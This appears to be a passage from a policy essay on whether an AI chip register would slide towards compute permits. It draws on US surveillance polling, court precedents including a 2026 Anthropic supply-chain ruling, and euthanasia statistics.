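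Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, though not mainly because of public opposition. *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* (Shutt, 2026) reports that negotiations stopped after President Trump chose Bill Pulte as temporary head of national intelligence, which alarmed Democrats. Legal experts also expected collection to continue until March 2027 under a court approval that was still in force. Even so, the need for renewal had forced Congress to debate the power as a whole several times, which a permanent law would not have done.

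### What Americans have said about surveillance since 2001

Public support fell on most measures as the emergency powers of 2001 became routine, although it should have grown if living with surveillance made people accept it. In January 2002, Gallup found that 47% of Americans wanted the government to take all necessary steps against terrorism even if these violated civil liberties, while 49% wanted it to stop short of that. By September the split was 33% to 62%, and in June 2015 it was 30% to 65%. Shortly before the Patriot Act passed, 55% told Pew that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, compared with 40% in 2011.

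Fear of terrorism also faded over these years, which could explain the falls and hide some growth in acceptance. It therefore helps to compare moments when people were similarly afraid. Pew Research Center and Quinnipiac University have repeatedly asked whether people are more concerned that anti-terrorism policies have gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough in protecting the country. Pew had always found more concern about protection until July 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, as BuzzFeed News' *Americans Are Now More Concerned About The Government Spying On Them* reported. By September 2014 the balance had swung back, which The Dish's *Civil Liberties Become A Lower Priority* (2014) attributed to fear.

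| Date | Pew: too far / not far enough | Quinnipiac: too far / not far enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (Quinnipiac: January, soon after an attempted airliner bombing) | 32% / 47% | 25% / 63% |
| July 2013, after Snowden's first disclosures | 47% / 35% | 46% / 39% |
| Winter 2013–14 | 44% / 39% | 51% / 33% |
| September 2014 | 35% / 50% | not asked |
| Late 2015, after the Paris attacks | 28% / 56% | 27% / 61% |
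| June 2016, after the Orlando nightclub shooting | not asked | 26% / 62% |
| February 2017 | not asked | 52% / 38% |

After the three scares in the Quinnipiac series, 63%, 61% and 62% of voters wanted the government to go further. The share did not rise over six more years of living with the powers. The swing in February 2017 came without a new attack on the scale of Orlando or a major new surveillance law. But a new president had just banned travel from several mainly Muslim countries in the name of security, and voters may have been reacting to him.

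These majorities depend heavily on the wording, so we can learn much only from changes in the answers to the same question. The blog emptywheel points out that about 10% of people consistently refused to choose between Pew's two answers. When another poll in March 2016 also offered "about right", 40% chose it, and the rest split evenly between "too far" and "not far enough". In 2011, Pew found that 40% thought ordinary people would have to give up some liberties, while AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) reports that nearly two-thirds were willing to sacrifice rights to fight terrorism that year.

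Questions about particular practices are more useful, because the practice stays the same from one poll to the next. *Americans warier of US government surveillance* (Tucker and Fingerhut, 2021) compares polls from 2011 and 2021. In 2011, Americans favoured letting the government read emails between people abroad without a warrant, by 47% to 30%. In 2021, they opposed it by 46% to 27%. Support for warrantless monitoring of internet searches fell from about half to about a quarter. The government had legal authority to collect the foreign emails throughout the decade, so if people took the law as a guide to what is right, other influences must have outweighed it.

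An earlier change in the law had little visible effect on public opinion. After the *New York Times* revealed in 2005 that the NSA was eavesdropping on Americans without court permission, 54% of respondents told Pew that it was generally right to do this to people with suspected terrorist ties. Congress gave part of the programme a legal basis in 2008, and Pew got very similar answers in 2009.

Six in ten Americans supported cameras in public places in 2021. AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) reports that this was lower than a decade earlier, even though cameras had spread. Support for random airport searches, including full-body scans and pat-downs, fell from a majority to 44%.

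Americans appear to have accepted some security measures but not others. *25 years after 9/11, Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (The Standard, 2026) reports an August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans said tighter airport security had been worth the disruption. But 65% of Americans opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor citizens' electronic communications without a warrant. Travellers can see what airport security does and which flight it protects, but they have to take the value of secret monitoring on trust.

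### Acceptance, resignation and changed behaviour

People may not protest monitoring for several reasons. Some think it is justified and may vote for more. Others think it is wrong but expect it to happen anyway. Still others change their behavior, for example by avoiding certain searches or keeping an opinion to themselves. They may then tell a pollster that they aren't worried, because they have stopped doing the things they worried about having monitored.

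In a March 2018 poll, 82% of Americans thought the government was monitoring its citizens, but only 18% thought its reasons for doing so were usually justified. Another 53% thought the reasons were sometimes justified. When asked about their own privacy, 53% were very or somewhat worried that the government would monitor them or invade it. These answers look more like resignation than acceptance, although people who were content with the monitoring might also answer "sometimes" if they thought agencies should use the power sparingly.

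Resigned voters add no support for B, but they may not resist it either, so they make small-change tolerance more likely. They would also probably back repeal if someone offered it. People who change their behaviour are harmed by A itself, whether or not B ever arrives. If the engineer abandons a lawful project to keep her cluster off a list, polls about the register won't measure the loss. To detect it, researchers would have to compare what cluster owners did before and after the register began.

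Studies of cameras and facial recognition can go wrong in a similar way, because cities whose residents already want cameras are more likely to install them. High support afterwards therefore doesn't show that residents got used to them. A convincing study would interview the same residents before and after, and compare them with residents of a similar city without new cameras. For a voluntary contact-tracing app, researchers would also need to follow people who delete it or never install it. Suppose 60 of 100 users like an app, and 20 of the 40 who dislike it delete it. Approval among users then rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind.

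### The public as a thermostat

The main rival to the attitude-altering slope predicts that people will want less of a policy once they get more of it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, developed the idea from American attitudes to government spending. The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) quotes his finding that when spending rose, the public's preference for more fell, and vice versa. In its simplest form, the model is

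$$R = P^{*} - P,$$

where *P* is the current level of a policy, *P*\* is the level the public wants, and *R* is how much more it wants. If people want monitoring at level 5 and have level 3, *R* is 2 and they ask for more. If the government goes to level 6, *R* becomes −1 and they ask for less.

Researchers have since found the pattern in several areas of spending. *Degrees of Democracy*, by Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, adds the condition that other things be equal, and *How government spending moves public opinion* (Sides 2013) describes work suggesting that the reaction depends on redistribution. The model does not require every voter to be well informed. In a Niskanen Center interview, *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Soroka agreed that many people know little about politics but said that the public as a whole often still responds sensibly to policy changes.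 The public does need some signal, and Wlezien expected the effect where a policy is clearly defined and prominent.

The surveillance polls fit the model only partly. As the model predicts, demand for tougher measures fell after the Patriot Act and was high after the USA Freedom Act cut them back. But demand had already recovered by September 2014, nine months before the Freedom Act passed, and terrorist attacks seem to have mattered more than laws. The model could reasonably explain this if attacks raise *P*\*, the level of protection people want. But unless someone measures *P*\* separately, the model can be made to fit almost any poll.

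The equation also shows a weakness in the "too far or not far enough" question, which measures only *R*. If the government's known powers grow and the same share of people still want it to go further, the level of power they want must have grown too. Quinnipiac's steady 61–63% could therefore hide some normalisation. The questions about reading emails and monitoring searches don't have this problem, and support for both practices fell.

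A thermostat and a slope can operate together. Suppose people would want monitoring at level 3 if there were none, and each extra level of monitoring raises the level they want by *a*. Then

$$P^{*} = 3 + aP,$$

and they stop asking for more when *P* = 3/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 0, that is level 3. If *a* is 0.5, it is level 6, because living with the power has doubled what they will accept. They keep asking for more indefinitely only if *a* is 1 or higher. So the engineer can reasonably fear that a register will shift the stopping point without claiming that the public will eventually accept anything.

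### Monitoring that most people never see

Most AI monitoring would take place in data centres and company offices, where the public would rarely notice it. People who don't know that a register or law exists can't react against it or infer from its existence that it is right, so the thermostat and the is-ought heuristic would both be weak among them. Those who did hear about it would probably find the subject complicated and have no firm opinion, which are two of the conditions under which Volokh expects attitudes to shift.

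Public trust in government may depend on which party holds the presidency. FOX 5 NY's *Terrorism fears in US have eased since 9/11* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 78% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats were confident that the government could protect citizens from terrorism. In 2021, under President Biden, 41% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats were confident. If trust in an AI regulator also depended on party, a register would do little to persuade voters who disliked the president in charge of it.

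Small-change tolerance seems the most likely pattern, but it would affect some owners more than others. A frontier developer has lawyers to read every rule change and lobbyists to fight the expensive ones. A university with 3,000 chips may learn that the threshold has fallen only when it receives a form. The register is therefore more likely to expand gradually to small owners than to become a permit system for everyone, because companies and journalists would notice a change as large as a permit law.

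General polls about AI regulation can't show which pattern public opinion will follow. If most people say the government should do more, they are comparing what they want with the few rules they know about. Under the thermostat pattern, this demand should shrink after a major AI law, whereas under an attitude-altering slope, support for the next step should grow. To tell the two apart, pollsters would have to ask the same people about compute permits before and after a register begins, and record whether they had heard of the register.

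The public would probably react more strongly if officials began reading people's conversations with AI systems, as critics of Plan A fear they could. That would be much closer to the monitoring that 65% of Americans opposed in 2026. But Snowden's disclosures came only after years of secret collection, and Congress passed the USA Freedom Act after public anger had faded, partly because sections of the Patriot Act were about to expire.

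Requiring the legislature to renew the chip register every few years would therefore help here too, especially if the agency had to publish the current threshold, the number of owners listed and how often officials searched the register. Members voting on renewal could then see how far the register had expanded since the last vote, even if no single change had made the news.

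## How precedent and equal treatment extend a power

If an owner sues over a chip register and loses, the judges' reasons for approving it stay in the law reports even if the legislature later chooses not to renew the register. Government lawyers can then cite those reasons to defend powers that nobody had proposed when the judges heard the case.

### Jackson's loaded weapon

US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson gave the best-known statement of this danger during the Second World War. In 1942 the army imposed a night curfew on people of Japanese descent on the West Coast, then ordered them to leave the area, sending most of them to detention camps. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen whose loyalty nobody questioned, stayed in San Leandro, California, and a court convicted him for it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944).

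Justice Black, writing for the majority, relied on *Hirabayashi* (1943), in which the Court had approved the curfew. He admitted that losing one's home was a "far greater deprivation" than having to stay in it from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. But he reasoned that both measures were closely related to preventing espionage and sabotage, so the reasons for the curfew also supported forcing people from their homes.

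Jackson dissented, though he did not claim to know that the general in charge, John DeWitt, was wrong. He accepted that a wartime commander has to succeed, and that it would be unrealistic to expect every military order to satisfy the Constitution. But he argued that judges cannot tell whether such an order is necessary. No court had taken evidence on that question, and the justices had only DeWitt's own unsworn report. Judges who review a military order will therefore end up accepting the army's word that it is necessary.

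Jackson thought the judges' approval of the order would do more lasting harm than the order itself. An order rarely outlives the emergency, and the next commander can revoke it. But once a court has declared it constitutional, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon", ready for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need. Each time judges repeat the principle, they establish it more firmly and extend it to new purposes.

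Jackson's evidence was *Hirabayashi*, in which the Chief Justice had written three times that the Court was ruling only on the curfew. Jackson had joined that opinion, and 18 months later he watched the majority use it to justify expelling people from their homes. He wrote that the Court was now claiming to have decided "the very things we there said we were not deciding". This should worry anyone who hopes a court will approve a chip register in narrow terms, because later judges will decide how far the ruling extends.

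The dates weaken the example a little. DeWitt issued his exclusion orders in the spring of 1942, a year before the Court ruled on the curfew, so *Hirabayashi* cannot have caused the expulsions. It only made them easier to approve afterwards. The Court also did not take the last step that Jackson feared. Black declined to rule on detention. On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the justices held that the government had no authority to keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal, though by then many families had spent more than two years in the camps.

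Jackson's remedy was also odd. He would have freed Korematsu but left the army alone, because he thought only public opinion could really restrain it. Barrett (2005), in *Justice Jackson's Korematsu Dissent*, admires his candour about how little judges can do against a wartime commander. But if the Court had followed Jackson, it would have avoided approving the army's actions without closing the camps.

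Justice Murphy, who also dissented, was more willing to examine the army's claims. He pointed out that the first exclusion order came nearly four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and that British boards had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian residents individually in six months. Murphy's approach gives people more protection if judges can get the facts, which they could not in *Korematsu*. In 1983 a federal judge threw out the conviction after researchers found that officials had withheld evidence contradicting DeWitt's report.

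### From Korematsu to the travel ban

The Supreme Court never used *Korematsu* to approve another mass expulsion of citizens. Later justices mostly cited it for a sentence near the start saying that courts must subject racial restrictions to the "most rigid scrutiny", and they used that sentence to help strike down school segregation in Washington, D.C., and state bans on interracial marriage. Jackson was right that people would use the opinion for new purposes, but he did not foresee that many of those purposes would be good.

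The Court finally disowned *Korematsu* in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), while upholding President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries by five votes to four. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided" and quoted Jackson's view that such an order had no place in law under the Constitution. He added that *Korematsu* had nothing to do with the travel ban, which did not mention religion and applied to foreigners seeking entry. Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the majority had replaced one gravely wrong decision with another because it had again accepted a thin claim of national security despite strong evidence of prejudice.

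Roberts and Sotomayor were arguing about different parts of *Korematsu*. After 2018, no government lawyer could cite the case to support rounding up citizens by race. But Jackson complained more generally that judges take the executive's word on security, and the travel ban ruling did nothing to end that deference. An AI safety power would almost always come with a security claim, so the deference matters more to the engineer than what happened to the racial rule.

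### Extension by analogy

The move from the curfew to the expulsions was an argument by analogy, in which a judge finds that a new case resembles an old one in the way that mattered. The result depends on how broadly the judge describes the old case.

In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who had refused a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), it let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded. Justice Holmes wrote that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", and *Jacobson* was the only precedent he cited. It supported Virginia's case only because he described it as a case about sacrifice for the public welfare, rather than about a small fine during an epidemic of a contagious disease.

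Even here, it is hard to say how much *Jacobson* contributed. Indiana had passed a sterilisation law in 1907, other states had followed, and Holmes already favoured eugenics. Without *Jacobson* he would probably have found another reason, but the ruling gave him a respectable one, which may have made it easier for seven colleagues to join him. American states sterilised some 60,000 people during the twentieth century.

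If a court upheld the chip register because "the state may require information about dangerous technology", a later government could cite that sentence to support a register of people who download open-weight models. Writing a narrow reason into the statute would make a ruling that broad less likely, though *Hirabayashi* shows that careful wording may not be enough.

### Extension through equal treatment

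People also ask courts to extend a power or a benefit because it already applies to someone like them. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how this can take a country further than its legislators chose. In its example, a legislature offers vouchers only for secular private schools, because most members prefer that to offering no vouchers or including religious schools. The judges would accept either alternative, but they think the secular-only program discriminates against religion, so they order vouchers for every private school. If they struck down the whole program instead, parents who had come to rely on vouchers would press the legislature to offer them for every private school, and members who had once preferred no vouchers to that might give in.

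Canadian courts widened access to assisted dying partly in response to equality claims. But such claims can also shrink a power. An Oklahoma law required sterilising people with three convictions for certain felonies, including theft, but exempted embezzlers. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942) because it treated similar offences differently. In principle, the state could have restored equality by sterilising embezzlers too. The ruling protected people from a practice that the Court had allowed in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), although it did not overrule that case.

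Equal-treatment arguments would probably extend a chip register through the legislature more than through the courts. If the statute exempted universities, a start-up with the same number of chips could complain, but American judges usually uphold such economic distinctions if they have some rational basis. The start-up would do better to lobby for an end to the exemption, and established companies already on the register might well help it. Judges would be much stricter about a limit on releasing model weights that exempted only some publishers, because publishing a model may count as speech.

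### Lines that cost too much to keep

A court or agency may also give up a sensible line because it is too hard to apply. American judges once held that a state could set prices only in businesses "affected with a public interest". Deciding which businesses qualified led to so many disputes that they eventually dropped the test and let legislatures regulate prices as they wished. The Volokh Conspiracy gives examples of the same difficulty expanding liberty. The Supreme Court extended religious exemptions to unusual personal beliefs partly because judges did not want to decide which beliefs were central to a faith. It also once came within one vote of abandoning the exception that lets governments ban obscenity.

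This may be the most likely legal route by which a chip register would expand. Suppose the statute covers chips used to train AI but exempts those used for climate models or films. The same processor can do all three jobs, and its owner can switch between them overnight. Officials would have to keep checking what each cluster was doing, and owners would dispute their findings. Within a few years the agency would probably ask to register every large cluster, whatever its use, and a court might agree that nothing else was workable. Enforcing the exemption would also require more intrusive inspections than registering all large clusters. A limit based on the number of chips is cruder, but inspectors would only have to count them.

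### Where the Court stopped

Courts extended a precedent on phone records for decades before the Supreme Court stopped them. *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 decision on dialled numbers, rested on the idea that the suspect had voluntarily revealed the numbers to the phone company. Lower courts applied this reasoning to the addresses on emails. The secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance relied on it to approve the NSA's collection of nearly everyone's phone records.

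In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the police had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone. By the logic of *Smith*, they needed no warrant because he had revealed his movements to his phone company. Five of the nine justices refused to extend *Smith* to these records. Roberts reasoned that a phone's location reveals much more than a list of dialed numbers, and that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone. The police now need a warrant for seven days or more of such records.

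The Supreme Court took 39 years to set this limit, and *Smith* still stands. *Carpenter* also expressly left open how the rule would apply to national security. An official who wanted to know what a customer was running in a rented data centre could argue that the customer had revealed it to the cloud company, just as the suspect in *Smith* had revealed his calls to the phone company. The customer could answer that a record of everything he asks an AI system is at least as revealing as his location. Either argument could win, so requiring a warrant in the statute itself would be safer.

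Two pairs of famous cases cannot show how often judges extend precedents. Lawyers remember *Buck* because it was shocking and *Carpenter* because it was surprising, but nobody keeps a list of the precedents that judges quietly declined to extend.

### When nobody goes to court

A power can also grow if officials keep using it and nobody objects. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and Justice Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard guide to presidential power. Jackson wrote that the president is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its will. He described a "zone of twilight" between the two, where Congress has said nothing and its inertia may invite the president to act alone.

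Justice Frankfurter went further in the same case. He thought that a long, unbroken executive practice that Congress knew about and never questioned could affect the meaning of the Constitution's grant of executive power. Truman's lawyers had cited earlier seizures as precedents, including one in 1941 that Jackson himself had defended as attorney general. Jackson refused to be bound by what he had said as an advocate. But past practice mattered more in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), when the Court upheld a deal with Iran that suspended Americans' legal claims, partly because presidents had long settled such claims and Congress had gone along.

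Frazier (2026), in *The End of the AI Binary*, uses Jackson's opinion to argue that the president cannot order developers to submit models for vetting before release. No statute provides for such an order, and he doubts that the Defense Production Act can authorise one. He places the order in the category where Jackson considered presidential power weakest, because Congress has held many hearings on AI since 2022 and chosen not to act. That seems too quick. Jackson put Truman's seizure in that category because Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents a power to seize plants in labour disputes. Hearings that end without a vote look more like Jackson's "zone of twilight", where repeated practice matters most.

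Several leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models voluntarily. If they did so for ten years, a president who wanted to make the tests compulsory could point to a settled custom. That would be weak support, because the custom would be to test only with the developer's consent. An order that developers had obeyed without suing would be a much stronger precedent. Companies that depend on government contracts may have good commercial reasons to obey such an order, and their compliance would help build a precedent that could be used against other companies.

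### Brakes on agencies

Since 2021 the Supreme Court has made it harder for American agencies to stretch old laws. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a 1944 public health law to stop landlords from evicting tenants across much of the country. The Court blocked this new use of a safety power in August 2021. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it named the principle the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance to show that Congress clearly granted it.

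In 2024 the Court also ended *Chevron* deference, a 1984 rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress created a chip register and an agency interpreted "registration" to include a requirement to get permission to compute, the agency would probably lose on either ground.

In February 2026 the Court applied similar limits to the president. It ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions, does not authorise tariffs. This is somewhat reassuring for the engineer, because the same law is an obvious one for a president to use against chips or foreign models. But importers had been paying the tariffs for about a year, and the president announced replacements under a different trade law the same day. A start-up that had to stop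 computing for a year might go out of business before it won its case.

These rulings protect people against officials who claim more power than a statute gives them, but not against a statute that is broad to begin with. Winter and Bullock want agencies to decide what counts as a frontier model, and Congress can still delegate that choice if it does so clearly. An agency that lowered its threshold under such a law would be doing what Congress told it to do.

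### The Anthropic rulings

In 2026 two federal courts reached different results when ruling on the government's use of its powers against an AI developer. The military had been using Anthropic's model Claude under a policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

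According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. When Anthropic refused, he applied the label under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

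In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on the first statute. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no more dangerous than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Hegseth had also proposed to treat the company as essential days before he called it a threat.

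On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. The law at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) covers technology that someone might "manipulate" so that it fails to work as intended. Anthropic said Congress had meant sabotage, but the judges held, two to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation too. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted the company had "noble intentions" but said the definition depended on what it did, not why.

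The conservative site RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the first statute refers to an "adversary", which implies hostility, while the second refers to "any person". Judge Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

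Her reading seems better, because nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and would therefore be manipulating its product on the majority's reading. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) notes that the government has typically reserved such labels for companies from hostile countries. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor". Jackson's point about the loaded weapon applies here, because the court's definition of "manipulate" would remain even if a new secretary withdrew the label.

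The case also shows the limits of ending *Chevron* deference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained what threats it had in mind. Judges who interpret a statute themselves can still read it broadly, and they may defer on the facts, especially in wartime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, when the same court refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict.

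The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Anthropic from selling to the rest of the government or to anyone else. The ruling may not last. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November on the ground that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

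The dispute gives the engineer good evidence that officials will use a security law against an AI company that has annoyed them, and that some judges will let them. But the law they used had nothing to do with AI safety, and they would have had it whether or not Congress created a chip register. So even without a register, the chance of such abuse is higher than she may have assumed, which reduces how much a register could add to it.

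### Which AI powers would reach a judge

Whether an AI safety power produces a precedent depends on whether someone has both the knowledge and the motive to sue.

| Power | Who could bring a case | What it would probably leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A developer whose application the agency refuses | Rulings on acceptable reasons for refusal |
| Mandatory testing with power to block release | A developer whose model the agency holds back | Rulings on delay, evidence and possibly free speech |
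| Limits on releasing weights | A developer or researcher who wants to publish | A ruling on whether model weights are speech |
| Chip registration | An owner who refuses to register | A ruling on what information the state may demand |
| Chip export rules | An exporter, on narrow grounds, because Congress has exempted these rules from most ordinary review | Few rulings and a growing body of executive practice |
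| Voluntary testing | Almost nobody, since developers have agreed to it | No ruling, but a custom that officials may cite |
| Secret searches of a register or data centre | Nobody, unless the search comes to light | No ruling, or one that the public cannot read |

Jackson would have worried about the powers at the top of the table, because a court that upheld them would leave a principle for others to use. Judges can also reject these powers, as Judge Lin did. The powers at the bottom set no such precedent, but people have no way to challenge them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had monitored them. Snowden's disclosures began less than four months later.

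Secrecy can produce precedents that nobody outside the government knows how to contest. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court heard only from the government when it approved the NSA's collection of phone records, and its reasoning stayed secret for years. In 2015 Congress required the government to publish the court's significant opinions where possible, and told its judges to appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A law creating a chip register could include both rules. It could also require the agency to tell owners within a year if officials search their entries, so that they know there is a search to challenge in court.

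## Whether predicted slopes occurred in euthanasia, gun and drug policy

Lower costs, evasion, changed attitudes and precedent could each lead a country from a chip register to compute permits, but we can't tell from this how often such slides happen. Opponents of assisted dying, gun registers and medical cannabis have predicted slides for decades, so we can check whether they happened.

### What a fair test needs

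It is easy to find slippery-slope warnings that came true and equally easy to find ones that failed. Volokh (2005), in *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes*, cites a 1989 *Boston Globe* editorial which said that a ban on discrimination against gay people would not put Massachusetts on a "slippery slope" towards gay marriage. In 2003 the state's highest court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage and used the ban as part of its reasoning. Volokh also quotes a Tennessee court that refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state because Tennessee might then have to accept harems and marriages between fathers and daughters. Tennessee now recognises interracial marriages but still rejects the other two kinds.

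A fair test therefore has to start from a prediction made beforehand. The prediction must define B, since "euthanasia will get out of hand" could describe almost any outcome. It also needs a time limit. The engineer is worried about what a government will do with the chip register in ten years. If permits arrive in 70 years, so much else will have changed that the register may have had little to do with them.

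Finally, we need to know what happened in places that never took the first step. If the two groups of places are otherwise alike, then

$$\text{added probability of B}\approx\frac{\text{places with A that reached B}}{\text{all places with A}}-\frac{\text{places without A that reached B}}{\text{all places without A}}.$$

Places that adopt a first step, A, are rarely like places that don't, because places that want the later step, B, are more likely to adopt A. Volokh admits that this could explain his own examples, since changing attitudes to sex may have produced both the earlier and later laws.

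### Killing without a request

Opponents of voluntary euthanasia have long warned that doctors who are allowed to kill patients on request will start killing patients who have not asked. Dutch researchers have tested this unusually well by drawing a sample of death certificates every few years since 1990 and sending questionnaires to the doctors concerned. For 2005 they asked about 6,860 deaths, and 78% of the doctors replied. *End-of-Life decisions in the Netherlands over 25 years* (van der Heide and van Delden, 2017) compares the answers from 1990 to 2015.

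| Year | Euthanasia, share of all deaths | Ending life without an explicit request, share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1995 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| 2001 | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 2005 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 2010 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Dutch courts had tolerated euthanasia since the 1980s, and a law regulating it took effect in 2002. Euthanasia became more common over the whole period, but killing without a request became rarer, the opposite of what opponents had predicted.

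The first Dutch survey could not show whether doctors had begun to end more lives without a request, because nobody had counted such deaths before the courts began to tolerate euthanasia. Its figure of 0.8% of deaths, or about 1,000 people a year, still caused alarm, and critics took it as proof that the slide had already happened. Better evidence came from 2001 and 2002, when researchers put the same questions to doctors in six European countries. Doctors had ended life without a request in about 0.6% of deaths in the Netherlands and 0.7% in Denmark, where euthanasia was a crime. The rate was lower in Sweden (0.2%) and Italy (0.1%), so legal euthanasia does not seem to explain why some countries have more such deaths than others.

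Belgium legalised euthanasia in 2002, and surveys from before and after allow a comparison. *Age-based disparities in end-of-life decisions in Belgium* explains that researchers used an identical questionnaire in 1998 and 2007. In Flanders, the Dutch-speaking half of the country, the share of deaths in which life was ended without the patient's request was 3.2% in 1998, 1.5% in 2001, 1.8% in 2007 and 1.7% in 2013. Most of the fall came before the law, so it can't be attributed to the law. But the surveys after 2002 show no sign of the predicted rise, and the highest rate was in 1998, when all euthanasia was illegal.

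Continuous deep sedation, in which doctors keep a dying patient unconscious until death, raises a serious doubt about the Dutch series. BioEdge reports that it was used in 18.3% of Dutch deaths in 2015, and warns that some of this may be "slow euthanasia" that escapes scrutiny. The share was about 8% ten years earlier. If one in 37 of the 2015 sedations had been a killing without a request, the total for such killings would have been back at its 1990 level. The questionnaires cannot rule this out. But the doctors answered anonymously, and those who wanted to hide a killing had as much reason to do so in 1990.

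Later figures for cancer patients also show little sign of a rise. Statistics Netherlands' *End-of-life care often involves pain or symptom management* reports that doctors supplied or administered a life-ending drug to 13% of the patients who died of cancer in 2021. Over 95% of these cases were euthanasia, so the rest, which include assisted suicides, made up less than 0.7% of cancer deaths.

Dutch authorities now openly accept ending the lives of some children who have not requested it, as opponents of euthanasia had feared. In 2005, Dutch paediatricians adopted a protocol under which a doctor may end the life of a newborn who is suffering hopelessly and unbearably, if the parents agree. In 2024 the government introduced similar rules for children under 12. These rules affect only a few children a year, and the 2005 protocol partly regulated an existing practice, since doctors had reported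 22 such deaths of newborns to prosecutors in the previous seven years.

The reason people gave for euthanasia may explain why the slide took this direction. *Developments in euthanasia practice in the Netherlands* (Kouwenhoven, van Thiel and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Dutch originally justified it by the doctor's duty to relieve unbearable suffering, and later put more weight on the patient's own wish. A newborn can suffer unbearably but cannot wish to die, so only the original reason covers newborns. The later reason points towards a different B, in which healthy old people who feel their lives are complete could ask for help to die. Dutch politicians have proposed this several times, but patients must still have a classifiable medical condition, as *Intentionally ending one's own life* notes.

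### Which patients qualify

Another common prediction is that assisted dying will begin with people who are about to die and then spread to people who are not. Oregon is the best evidence against it. Voters there approved a law in 1994 that took effect in 1997. It lets a doctor prescribe a lethal drug to a mentally capable adult who is likely to die within six months, and the patient must take the drug without help. Almost 30 years later, all these conditions still apply, although the legislature has let doctors shorten the waiting period for patients who are very close to death, and the state has dropped its residency requirement. More than ten other American states have copied the law, and none has abandoned the six-month limit.

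Canada widened eligibility much further in much less time. *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying, 2026) sets out the steps. In *Carter* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent adults whose "grievous and irremediable" condition caused them intolerable suffering. Parliament's 2016 law was narrower, requiring that a patient's natural death be "reasonably foreseeable". In *Truchon* (2019), a Quebec court ruled against that requirement, and in 2021 Parliament opened a second route for people who were not close to death.

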